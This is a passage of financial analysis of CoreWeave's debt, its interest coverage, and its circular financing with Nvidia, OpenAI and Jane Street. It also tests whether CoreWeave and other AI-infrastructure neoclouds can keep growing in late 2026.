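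| | Operating income ÷ net interest | Adjusted EBITDA ÷ net interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | below zero | 2.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| Q2 2026 | below zero | 2.4 |
| Q3 2026 | 0.24 | at least 2.1 |

CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA was at least twice its interest expense in the third quarter of 2026, which explains how it can keep up its payments while reporting large losses. However, CoreWeave must also use that money to repay the loan principal and eventually replace its chips. Its operating income, which is calculated after depreciation of the chips, was only 24 cents for each dollar of interest.

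The ratio is low partly because some of the interest in any quarter is on debt for machines that are not yet running. If the company stopped expanding, those machines would start to earn revenue and coverage would probably improve. But interest was 23% of revenue in both third quarters, even though revenue nearly tripled between them, so growth had not yet made the debt easier to service. CoreWeave's quarterly filing attributed the increase in interest mainly to larger borrowing, according to EconoTimes.

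CoreWeave expected interest expense of $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its full-year forecast implied adjusted operating income of $747–847 million for that quarter, or 65 to 81 cents per dollar of interest, up from 45 cents in the third quarter on the same calculation.

CoreWeave expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $20–21 billion by the end of 2026, or a little over $5 billion a quarter. If interest stayed at about $1.1 billion a quarter, the company would need an operating margin of around 21% to cover it, compared with 6% in the third quarter. If CoreWeave assumed a four-year useful life for its equipment, depreciation would be 50% higher and the margin would have to improve by far more.

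## Suppliers and customers that are also investors

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns part of the company and rents computing capacity from it. OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, both customers, also hold CoreWeave shares. Critics call such arrangements circular financing.

### What makes financing circular

Financing is circular when a company receives money from another party and spends it on that party's products. If Nvidia buys new CoreWeave shares and CoreWeave spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia has helped pay for its own sales. Financing is also circular when a company gives a customer money or shares and the customer then buys the company's service.

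In ordinary supplier credit, which has no such loop, the supplier delivers the goods and lets the buyer pay later. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, CoreWeave converted $1.5 billion it owed for equipment into formal financing from equipment makers. The supplier loses money if the buyer fails, but anyone who reads the buyer's balance sheet can see the debt.

A strategic shareholding is a stake in a business partner, bought for profit or influence. The investment can fund the partner's purchases only if the partner receives the cash. If Nvidia bought CoreWeave shares from another shareholder, that shareholder would receive the cash, and CoreWeave would have no more money for chips.

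In a sham sale, the parties trade something neither needs so that they can report revenue. Some telecoms companies did this around 2001 by swapping network capacity. A circular deal can involve a real product that the buyer wants, so circularity alone is not evidence of fraud.

The main deals between CoreWeave and these linked parties are below. Magnetar, already a lender and shareholder, also became a customer.

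| Date | Party | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Nvidia | begins renting computing | $320 million paid by end of 2024 |
| August 2024 | Magnetar | deposit for computing | $230 million |
| March 2025 | Nvidia | shares in the public offering | about $250 million |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | receives shares with its first contract | $350 million |
| September 2025 | Nvidia | order for unsold capacity | $6.3 billion |
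| January 2026 | Nvidia | new shares | $2 billion |
| April 2026 | Jane Street | computing contract | about $6 billion |
| April 2026 | Jane Street | new shares at $109 | $1 billion |
| December 2026 | Jane Street | shares and warrants | $3 billion |

### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder, customer and guarantor

By the end of 2024, Nvidia had paid CoreWeave $320 million, equal to about 15% of CoreWeave's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024. CoreWeave did not name its second-largest customer of 2024, but that customer provided about $290 million of revenue, so it may well have been Nvidia.

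Nvidia owned 17.9 million CoreWeave shares before the public offering and 24.3 million by September 2025, according to cryptonewz (2025). At $40 each, the extra shares would have cost about $255 million, which supports the anonymous reports of Nvidia's order in the offering. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show a private sale of 23 million new shares for about $2 billion, or roughly $87 each. The date and amount match Nvidia's January investment. If Nvidia had sold nothing by then, it held about 9% of CoreWeave's shares but only 3% of the votes.

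Nvidia has given CoreWeave a more unusual guarantee. Under an order form from September 2025, it must buy capacity that CoreWeave's other customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion* explains that CoreWeave first offers the capacity to those customers and Nvidia takes what is left. Verdict reported that the obligation lasts until 13 April 2032 and applies only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available. The guarantee therefore protects CoreWeave if demand is weak, but not if a data center is finished late.

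Spread evenly over the period, $6.3 billion is about $950 million a year, only a little more than CoreWeave's net interest expense for the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money would help during a slump but would not be enough to sustain the company by itself.

Nvidia said the agreement ensures that it will have computing capacity when it needs it, which is plausible because it rents from CoreWeave. But a company that mainly wanted computing capacity would normally reserve a fixed amount, and Nvidia agreed to take whatever capacity other customers don't buy. It also benefits if the guarantee makes CoreWeave more willing to buy Nvidia's chips, and lenders more willing to finance them, before every customer has signed.

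### Following Nvidia's $2 billion

The January investment is the clearest case of circular financing among these deals. The financing is circular even if CoreWeave spends this money on something other than Nvidia chips, because chips are its largest purchase anyway. The calculations below assume that 60% of CoreWeave's equipment spending reaches Nvidia, directly or through server makers.

1. Nvidia pays $2 billion for new shares, and CoreWeave receives $1.985 billion after costs.
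2. CoreWeave adds this to cash from customers and lenders. It spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment that quarter, so Nvidia's money could have covered about a quarter of the total.
3. If CoreWeave spends all of Nvidia's money on equipment, about $1.2 billion returns to Nvidia as chip sales.
4. Nvidia records the $1.2 billion as revenue. The $2 billion it paid is not an expense, because it received shares in return.

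On 4 December 2026, the 23 million shares were worth $1.1 billion, at about $48 each, leaving Nvidia with a $0.9 billion loss. If CoreWeave could not have bought the chips without Nvidia's investment, the loss was in effect a discount that Nvidia's chip revenue does not show. If CoreWeave would have bought the chips anyway, the loss came only from a bad investment.

The effect on chip sales could be much larger than $1.2 billion because CoreWeave borrows against its equipment. When lenders cover 70% to 90% of the cost, $2 billion from the parent company supports $6.7–20 billion of equipment. Nvidia receives $4–12 billion of that, again assuming its share is 60%. Most of the money comes from lenders, who have their own reasons to check that a customer will pay, but they would not lend it without the parent's contribution.

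### OpenAI, Jane Street and Magnetar

The free shares that CoreWeave gave OpenAI are more like a rebate than an investment, and CoreWeave records them as a "contract incentive". They were worth 1.6% of the $22.4 billion that OpenAI had committed by September 2025. CoreWeave deducts their value from revenue, so they do not inflate its sales.

Jane Street buys both computing and shares from CoreWeave, which buys nothing of note from Jane Street, so the money flows only one way. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) nevertheless connects the two, describing the April share purchase as a "strategic investment" that followed the larger computing contract.

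The prices Jane Street pays for computing and for CoreWeave shares may not be independent. A customer could agree to pay too much for computing in exchange for cheap shares, which would inflate CoreWeave's revenue at the expense of existing shareholders, whose stakes would be diluted. The April deal gives little sign of this, because Jane Street paid $109 a share for stock that had lost more than half its value by December, as Stanciuc noted. The December units were probably cheaper than they looked because they included warrants, but Jane Street had signed the $6 billion contract eight months earlier.

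Magnetar's deposit was harder to classify. One of its funds paid $230 million in advance for computing that the start-ups in its portfolio could use at an agreed hourly rate. If either side ended the agreement early without cause, CoreWeave had to return the unused deposit multiplied by a factor that rose from 1.06 to 1.73 over the term. A factor of 1.73 is equivalent to interest of roughly 15% a year over the initial four years, or roughly 10% if the fund extended the term to six. In early 2025 CoreWeave reclassified a $230 million customer deposit as debt. The amount matches Magnetar's, so this was almost certainly the same deposit, made a few months earlier.

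### The criticism and the replies

The argument against these deals has three premises. The first is that they overstate independent demand, because a sale that the seller helped to finance is weaker evidence that anyone wants the product at that price. Defenders reply that customers are using the computing capacity. In August 2026, according to Fortune, Intrator said that prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that CoreWeave had no spare capacity.

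High prices are good evidence that customers want the computing, but they do not show where the customers get the money. An AI developer that has just raised money from investors can bid up rental prices even if its own business will never cover them. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, so some of what OpenAI pays CoreWeave may have originally come from Nvidia.

The second premise is that the deals make the parties more likely to fail at the same time. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to rent CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Nvidia could afford this, since its revenue exceeded $200 billion in the year to January 2026. Even $950 million a year in unwanted rent would be minor. CoreWeave is more exposed, because the companies most likely to buy its shares would have the least reason to do so in a slump. Jane Street is a partial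 exception, since it earns its money from trading.

OpenAI's CoreWeave shares were worth less than 2% of its commitments, which supports defenders' further argument that the stakes are small compared with the contracts. The argument does not hold for Jane Street, which has agreed to invest $4 billion in CoreWeave securities and has a computing contract of about $6 billion. Nvidia's $2 billion investment equals nearly a third of its capacity order.

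The third premise is that outsiders cannot see who bears the risk. Nvidia's guarantee shows how this could happen. If Nvidia had to buy $950 million of unsold capacity in a year, CoreWeave would still report the payments as revenue. They would be about 7% of total revenue at the 2026 level, below the 10% at which CoreWeave must disclose a major customer. Annual disclosures about dealings with large shareholders might still reveal the payments, but later.

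Suppliers in other industries also help buyers finance purchases, as aircraft manufacturers do for airlines and carmakers do for drivers. Nvidia has a further motive to support neoclouds, because its largest customers, the hyperscalers, are designing their own chips. Its investments would therefore make commercial sense even if it had no wish to inflate sales. But this motive does not reduce the risk to CoreWeave's other investors, who need to know whether demand would survive without Nvidia's help.

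### How much depends on the linked parties

The revenue or funding CoreWeave would lose without Nvidia, OpenAI and Jane Street is a fairer test than the size of any one deal. The backlog row uses the full announced value of their contracts, although CoreWeave has already delivered some of what OpenAI ordered and may not count Nvidia's order in its backlog.

| | Linked parties | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
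| Revenue, 2023 and 2024 | $0.32 billion | $2.1 billion | 15% |
| Backlog, September 2026 | $34.7 billion | $132.5 billion | 26% |
| Debt and equity secured in 2025 | $0.25 billion | about $18 billion | 1% |
| Net new debt and private share sales, January–September 2026 | $3.0 billion | $28.9 billion | 10% |
| Shares and units sold for cash in 2026 | $6.0 billion | $6.65 billion | 90% |

The revenue figures give the critics limited support. OpenAI accounts for about two-thirds of the $34.7 billion, and a 1.6% rebate in shares is unlikely to have persuaded it to buy computing it did not want. Without OpenAI, the linked share of the backlog falls to about 9%. Microsoft and Meta, which matter more to CoreWeave's revenue, took no part in these share deals. CoreWeave would still have a very large backlog without Nvidia's and Jane Street's contracts.

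The funding figures are more worrying. Linked parties supplied only a tenth of the outside money in the first nine months of 2026, but nearly all of the equity for the year. The parent company has to pay for part of each project, so a shortage of equity can hold up a much larger amount of borrowing. Cape Fear Advisors argued in August that anyone who bought CoreWeave's shares to fund that part would need some other benefit too. For Nvidia, that benefit is its chip sales. For Jane Street, it is computing and, since December, warrants.

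CoreWeave could probably have found other buyers for its shares at some price. It sold about $650 million of shares on the open market in the last quarter of 2026. In January, before the sell-off in its bonds, it might have been able to borrow the $2 billion that Nvidia provided, which would have cost $195 million a year at the 9.75% it paid on its April bonds. Money from suppliers and customers therefore made CoreWeave's growth cheaper in early 2026. By December, CoreWeave's bonds yielded far more, and that money had become much harder to replace.

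### Telecoms suppliers around 2000

Critics often compare these deals to the loans telecoms equipment makers gave their customers during the internet boom. By 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker of this equipment, had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, equal to roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many borrowers were young companies building networks before they had enough subscribers to pay for them. When investors stopped funding these companies, Lucent lost money on the loans and lost the sales. Winstar, a wireless company that Lucent had agreed to finance with up to $2 billion, went bankrupt in April 2001.

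Nvidia's January investment and its capacity order total $8.3 billion, about as much as Lucent's commitments but only around 4% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Nvidia also supports other companies. In August 2026 it announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Much of that may come from the investment firms and their clients, so the total is a poor measure of Nvidia's own risk, but it shows that supplier-backed financing had grown far beyond CoreWeave.

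CoreWeave is also in a better position than Lucent's borrowers were. It usually orders chips after a customer has signed a take-or-pay contract, and its machines were fully rented in 2026. The telecoms companies built before they had found customers, and much of the fibre they laid sat unused for years.

The comparison is most useful as a warning that real demand can arrive too late to repay debt. Internet traffic kept growing after the crash, and people eventually used much of the new fibre, but not soon enough for many of the companies that had borrowed to lay it. CoreWeave's lenders likewise need its customers to pay over about five years, and chips lose value much faster than fibre.

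### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that this financing deepens the connections between parts of the global financial system, making trouble in one part more likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and is not a forecast of losses (Faisal, *Bank of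 England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

CoreWeave is not on that list, and its $46.9 billion of debt is small compared with $4 trillion, but its loans show the kind of connection the Bank had in mind. Meta has committed to pay CoreWeave, and that commitment serves as security for CoreWeave's lenders. If Meta failed to pay, both the lenders and CoreWeave's shareholders, including Nvidia and Jane Street, would lose money. The Bank found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient.

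## Whether neoclouds can sustain their growth

CoreWeave could deliver on every contract it has signed and still be unable to pay for the equipment that new ones require. It could also grow for years without earning its shareholders a return. Delivery, growth and shareholder returns all depend on where the money for equipment comes from.

### The funding identity

A company can pay for equipment only with cash that it earns, borrows, raises from shareholders or already has:

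*capital expenditure = operating cash (including prepayments) + new debt + new equity + cash drawn down*

New debt means borrowing minus repayments. The last term is negative if the company's cash rises over the period. The table relies mainly on the second-quarter results that CoreWeave (2026) published in August. "Other payments" covers joint ventures, capped calls and similar items. The 2025 debt figure is the remainder after the other lines are accounted for, so it already reflects these payments.

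| $ billion | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital expenditure** | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Customer prepayments | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Other operating cash | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| New debt | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| New equity | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Cash drawn down | −2.1 | −2.8 |
| Other payments | – | −1.3 |

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave paid another $9.4 billion for equipment. Operations supplied $2.0 billion, all of it from prepayments. The other $7.5 billion came from new debt and cash reserves. CoreWeave raised almost no equity that quarter.

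In the first nine months of 2026, outside investors and lenders supplied 76 cents of each dollar of CoreWeave's capital expenditure, up from 71 cents in 2025. Prepayments covered 15 cents, and the ordinary business of renting out computers covered the remaining 9. CoreWeave was therefore no closer to paying for its own growth than a year earlier.

The identity includes only cash. CoreWeave's debt rose by $13.4 billion in 2025, far more than the $7.9 billion in the table. The difference is probably equipment that suppliers financed directly, which adds to debt without any cash passing through CoreWeave's bank account.

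### Whether CoreWeave has enough power

Between $59 billion and $96 billion of CoreWeave's September 2026 backlog probably depended on capacity that was not yet running. The company needs another 1.3 to 2.1 gigawatts to deliver that part of the backlog, based on five-year contracts and recent revenue of about $9 billion a year per gigawatt. It would need less at the higher prices it charged in late 2026.

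CoreWeave had about 2.9 gigawatts of power under contract but not yet active, according to Global Data Center Hub. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted capacity is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, where grid connections and permits could take longer. If none of the foreign capacity became available, CoreWeave would still have about 1.6 gigawatts to bring into use, near the middle of the range it needs.

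CoreWeave expected to add about 1 gigawatt of active power in 2026. At that pace, it would finish building the capacity for its existing contracts between early and late 2028. It has therefore secured roughly enough power, and the greater risks are that sites open late or that the company runs out of money before finishing them.

### A test with no new contracts

Suppose CoreWeave signs no new contracts after September 2026 and uses all its spare cash to repay debt. The test makes these assumptions:

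1. CoreWeave delivers the whole $132.5 billion backlog over six years, and every customer pays. It earns 36% of the revenue in the first two years, 39% in the next two and 25% in the last two.
2. Customers have already paid about $12 billion of the total. CoreWeave credits this amount evenly over the six years.
3. Operating costs, excluding depreciation and share-based pay, take 35% of revenue. They took 41% in the second quarter of 2026, but that included rent on unfinished sites, and management expects higher margins on newer contracts.
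4. CoreWeave still has to pay $30 billion for equipment, two-thirds of it in the first year and the rest in the second.
5. Debt costs 7.9% a year, CoreWeave's average in the third quarter.
6. CoreWeave owes $46.9 billion. It has $6.9 billion of cash, the amount it held in June, and $3.6 billion from the December share sales, which leaves net debt of $36.4 billion.
7. Machines earn nothing after their current contracts end, and CoreWeave stops paying to run them.

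The $30 billion is the roughest estimate here. About $80 billion of the backlog, near the middle of the earlier range, needs new capacity. Judging by the size of the first Meta loan, each dollar of contract revenue requires about 50 cents of equipment, so the equipment would cost about $40 billion in total. CoreWeave had roughly $20 billion of equipment waiting to enter service in June, but it also had about $10 billion of unpaid bills and accrued costs.

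| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Backlog | 132.5 |
| Prepayments already received | −12.0 |
| Operating costs | −46.4 |
| Equipment still to pay for | −30.0 |
| Interest | −14.7 |
| **Available to repay debt** | 29.4 |
| Net debt | −36.4 |
| **Shortfall** | −7.0 |

On these assumptions, the existing contracts repay about four-fifths of CoreWeave's net debt. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

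| Assumption | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment still to pay for: $15 billion or $45 billion | $15 billion surplus | $30 billion shortfall |
| Operating costs: 30% or 40% of revenue | $2 billion surplus | $16 billion shortfall |
| Interest rate: 6% or 10% | $3 billion shortfall | $13 billion shortfall |
| Customers fail to pay: none or 10% of revenue | $7 billion shortfall | $24 billion shortfall |

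The result depends most on the cost of the remaining equipment, which has the widest plausible range. CoreWeave also has to pay for the equipment early, so it would owe interest on any extra spending for years. The $30 billion estimate could be too high, because CoreWeave bought a lot of equipment between June and September. It could also be too low if the newest chips cost more per dollar of revenue.

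CoreWeave could close a $7 billion gap by renting the machines out again. Within the six years, the current contracts would free computing time worth about $38 billion at the original prices as they expire. Renting out all of it at a little over half those prices would close the gap, although some of the machines would be more than six years old by then.

CoreWeave would still have to borrow if it stopped growing. In the test, its net debt rises by almost $10 billion in the first year because it pays for equipment before it receives most of the revenue. CoreWeave would also have to repay or refinance the $11.0 billion of debt due in 2027.

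The test understates the burden of rent. CoreWeave's operating lease liabilities doubled in the six months to June 2026, reaching $16.3 billion, and many of the leases run for years after the customer contracts end.

### How fast the available money allows it to grow

At 50 cents of equipment per dollar of contract revenue, a five-year contract needs $2.50 of equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue. CoreWeave therefore has to buy about $25 billion of equipment to add $10 billion of yearly revenue.

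The financing announced in late 2026 left the parent company with roughly $6 billion to $8 billion for equipment and other costs through 2027. If lenders to the subsidiaries cover 80% of the equipment cost, this money supports $30 billion to $40 billion of purchases and $12 billion to $16 billion of extra yearly revenue. If they cover 70%, the extra yearly revenue is $8 billion to $11 billion.

This would raise revenue from the third-quarter rate of $14.6 billion a year to between $23 billion and $31 billion a year by early 2028. CoreWeave expects to reach $20 billion to $21 billion a year by the end of 2026, so its yearly rate would grow by about 10% to 50% in 2027, after more than tripling in 2026.

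Neoclouds could grow faster with more prepayments, supplier credit or share sales, or with higher rental prices. As Global Data Center Hub points out, higher prices already explained much of the improvement in CoreWeave's forecasts in November, when the company raised its forecasts for revenue and profit but not for active power. Price increases need no new machines, but they may not last.

### What shareholders need

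CoreWeave had roughly 620 million shares after the December transactions, worth around $30 billion at the 4 December price of about $48. For investors to earn 10% a year for five years without a dividend, the company would have to be worth $48 billion at the end, and more if it issued new shares.

If investors then valued the company at 15 times its yearly profit, it would need a profit of $3.2 billion after tax, or about $4.3 billion before a 25% tax. Interest was on course to reach $4.4 billion a year, so operating profit would have to be about $8.7 billion. With an operating margin of 20%, up from 6% in the third quarter, that would require $43 billion of revenue, a little more than twice the annual rate CoreWeave expected to reach by the end of 2026.

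If revenue stayed at $20.5 billion a year, the margin would have to be 42%. CoreWeave could lower the required margin by paying down debt, but in the no-growth test, little money is left for shareholders even after six years of repayments. At this share price, shareholders therefore need much better margins as well as growth that doesn't add too much interest expense.

CoreWeave's revenue per share has grown even though the company has issued new shares. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the average number of shares rose 13%, while quarterly revenue per share rose from about $2.49 to $4.67. But the company now has far more debt, which ranks ahead of shareholders' claims.

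Insider Monkey's *Wall Street Sees CoreWeave Anywhere From $74 to $250* attributes the spread in analysts' price targets to "almost incompatible valuation frameworks". A wide range is unsurprising for a company with this much debt, because a small change in the estimated value of the business causes a larger change in the value of its shares. If the business is worth $80 billion and net debt is $40 billion, the shares are worth $40 billion. Valuing the business 25% higher, at $100 billion, raises the value of the shares by 50%, to $60 billion. By 4 December CoreWeave's shares traded well below the lowest target.

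### The case for sustained growth

The optimistic case rests on five premises.

1. **Demand exceeds supply.** This was true in 2026, but the backlog runs into the 2030s, and the present shortage says little about demand that far ahead.

2. **Contracts are firm.** CoreWeave has disclosed no large cancellation, but its contracts protect it much less if it delivers late.

3. **Loans repay themselves.** A five-year contract can probably repay the loan for its own chips, but it also has to support the parent company's other costs. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave itself is liable for $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion of debt, and the no-growth test suggests that existing contracts may not repay all of it.

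4. **Borrowing gets cheaper.** It did until May 2026, but then both secured and unsecured borrowing became more expensive. This premise is the weakest of the five.

5. **Chips keep earning after the first contract.** The evidence so far is encouraging, but it comes from a shortage and from few renewals.

CoreWeave can fulfill its existing contracts without cheaper borrowing, as long as lenders keep lending. Fast growth requires either cheaper borrowing or much larger prepayments from customers. Shareholders depend most on what the chips earn after their first contract ends, because revenue from that contract mainly repays lenders.

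### The view that CoreWeave is "structurally challenged"

Others shared the view of the analyst whom Dina quoted in November 2026. On 21 September the investment firm Rothschild Redburn began covering CoreWeave with a sell rating. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave and Nebius Just Got Sell Ratings* describes the firm's criticism as an attack on the business model, not just the share price. Before the listing, the technology writer Ed Zitron described CoreWeave in *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb* (2025) as one of the most "rotten" companies he had covered.

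The view can be broken down into four premises.

1. **CoreWeave has promised more than it can pay.** Bearish analysts told Fortune in November 2025 that its commitments looked too large for its revenue and cash flow. By June 2026 it had $20.9 billion of liabilities due within a year and $9.5 billion of cash and other short-term assets. It owes $2.7 billion of those liabilities in computing time and not in cash. For most of the rest, it depends on new financing or on cash it has yet to earn.

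2. **The machines earn less than the money behind them costs.** In the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave's adjusted operating income was $1.5 billion at a yearly rate. It had roughly $27 billion of equipment in use in June, after depreciation, so the return was at most about 5.6%, compared with a 7.9% cost of debt. The fourth-quarter forecast implies about $3.2 billion a year, which would be a 7.9% return on $40 billion of equipment. CoreWeave could therefore be close to earning its cost of debt by the end of 2026, though not the higher return that shareholders expect.

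3. **CoreWeave can never stop spending.** Critics cited by BNN Bloomberg argue that each new generation of chips forces another round of purchases. Depreciation gives a rough measure of what it costs to replace worn-out machines. On the fourth-quarter forecast, CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA would fall about $300 million short of covering interest and depreciation, so it would still need outside money just to maintain its fleet. The gap was about $470 million in the third quarter.

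4. **Lenders will eventually refuse.** Buyers of unsecured bonds nearly did in October 2026. CoreWeave could still raise secured loans and equity in December, but increasingly on terms that favoured secured lenders and new investors over existing shareholders.

The first three premises describe CoreWeave accurately as of late 2026, but they do not show that the problem is structural, because much of the interest is on debt for machines that don't yet generate revenue. If margins keep rising as those machines come into use, the weakness will have been a temporary effect of construction. The critics will have been right if growth slows and operating profit still doesn't cover interest.

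Zitron's title implied a collapse, but twenty months after its listing CoreWeave had grown much larger and had disclosed no default. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because new investors supplied most of the money for that growth.

### Competition from hyperscalers

Hyperscalers borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave. Meta pays about two percentage points less on its November 2026 notes than CoreWeave pays on its average debt. For $100 million of equipment that brings in $40 million of revenue a year, financed with an evenly repaid loan, the difference is about $1 million a year. CoreWeave could make up for this by using its chips slightly better. If it borrowed at the 16% yield on its unsecured bonds, the disadvantage would grow to about $5 million a year, or 13% of revenue, and would be much harder to make up.

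Customers' existing software is another obstacle. *CoreWeave's next test* (Vellante, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 current and prospective CoreWeave customers, nine of them at large enterprises. Vellante found that scarce GPUs brought customers to CoreWeave, while its performance, cost and service gave them reasons to stay. But the hyperscalers still ran many of these companies' other applications, and some successful trials of CoreWeave's service did not lead to a contract.

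The interviews support CoreWeave's claim that it offers more than access to chips, but they are weak evidence about its largest customers. The sample was only 13 people, and it was probably favourable because they had chosen or tried the service. A hospital or retailer also buys computing differently from Meta.

Hyperscalers also still rent computing capacity from other companies. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX until June 2029 for about $30 billion. The deal shows that neoclouds have to compete with large companies from other industries for these orders.

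### How far CoreWeave stands for other neoclouds

Four other companies illustrate how much neoclouds differ. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, emerged from the former parent company of the Russian internet group Yandex. IREN, an Australian company, mined Bitcoin before it moved into AI. Lambda and Crusoe are American and were still private at the end of 2025. The table describes these four companies and CoreWeave at about that time.

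| | Large customers | Contract length | Debt | Sites | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | about five years | $21.4 billion | mostly leased | $5.13 billion in 2025 |
| Nebius | Microsoft ($17.4 billion), Meta ($3 billion) | about five years | about $4 billion, mostly convertible notes | owned and leased | about $0.5 billion in 2025 |
| IREN | Microsoft ($9.7 billion) | five years | over $3 billion, mostly convertible notes | owned | $240 million in July–September 2025, almost all from Bitcoin |
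| Lambda | Microsoft, Nvidia | several years | not published | mostly leased | not published |
| Crusoe | Oracle, for OpenAI's use | long leases | largely in project companies | develops its own with partners | not published |

Other neoclouds finance large contracts much as CoreWeave does. IREN's agreement with Microsoft, for example, included a 20% prepayment, near the middle of CoreWeave's usual range. To serve the contract, IREN agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment from Dell, or about 60 cents per dollar of contract revenue, compared with 50 cents in the no-growth test. At 60 cents, CoreWeave's remaining equipment bill would be $38 billion instead of $30 billion, and its shortfall about $19 billion instead of $7 billion.

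Other neoclouds face a different mix of risks from CoreWeave. IREN owns its sites, so it has no landlord to pay if a customer leaves, but it has to finance the buildings as well as the chips. Nebius and IREN relied mainly on convertible notes, so they risked diluting shareholders more than incurring high interest costs. Crusoe is partly a landlord. At its largest project, in Abilene, Texas, it supplies a building and electricity, so it bears less of the risk that chips lose value.

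Size has mixed effects. CoreWeave has more customers and a longer record with lenders than the smaller companies. A single delayed site can determine a smaller company's results for the year, but smaller companies have less debt to refinance.

The five companies' businesses are linked because Microsoft was a large customer of four of them and Nvidia supplied chips to all five. If Microsoft rented less, several neoclouds would have machines to re-rent at the same time, and each would find it harder to get a good price. Investors can therefore reasonably treat bad news about demand at CoreWeave as bad news for the others, though a delay at one of CoreWeave's building sites is much weaker evidence about them.

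### The share offerings postponed in autumn 2026

Phillips and Peck saw the delayed offerings around the October sell-off, including that of Nvidia-backed Firmus, as a sign that investors were uncomfortable with some AI-related valuations. John Atkins of PitchBook told them that CoreWeave was a "bellwether" for sentiment about the riskier companies that depend on hyperscalers' spending. He also saw its falling bonds as a warning about what investors would pay for similar companies.

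Investors were still willing to fund some AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering the following month. Investors seem to have distinguished between a fast-growing AI developer and companies that must borrow heavily to serve such developers. The offering also helped neoclouds indirectly, because it gave one of their largest potential customers more money to pay for computing.

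Postponing a share offering can delay a neocloud's equipment purchases by much more than the amount it planned to raise, because lenders require the parent company to pay part of the cost. If lenders cover 80%, postponing a $500 million offering can hold up $2.5 billion of purchases. A company that has not yet ordered the chips can wait a few months, but one that has already signed leases and promised customers a delivery date may have to accept more expensive debt or a lower share price, as CoreWeave did when it listed for less than it had planned.
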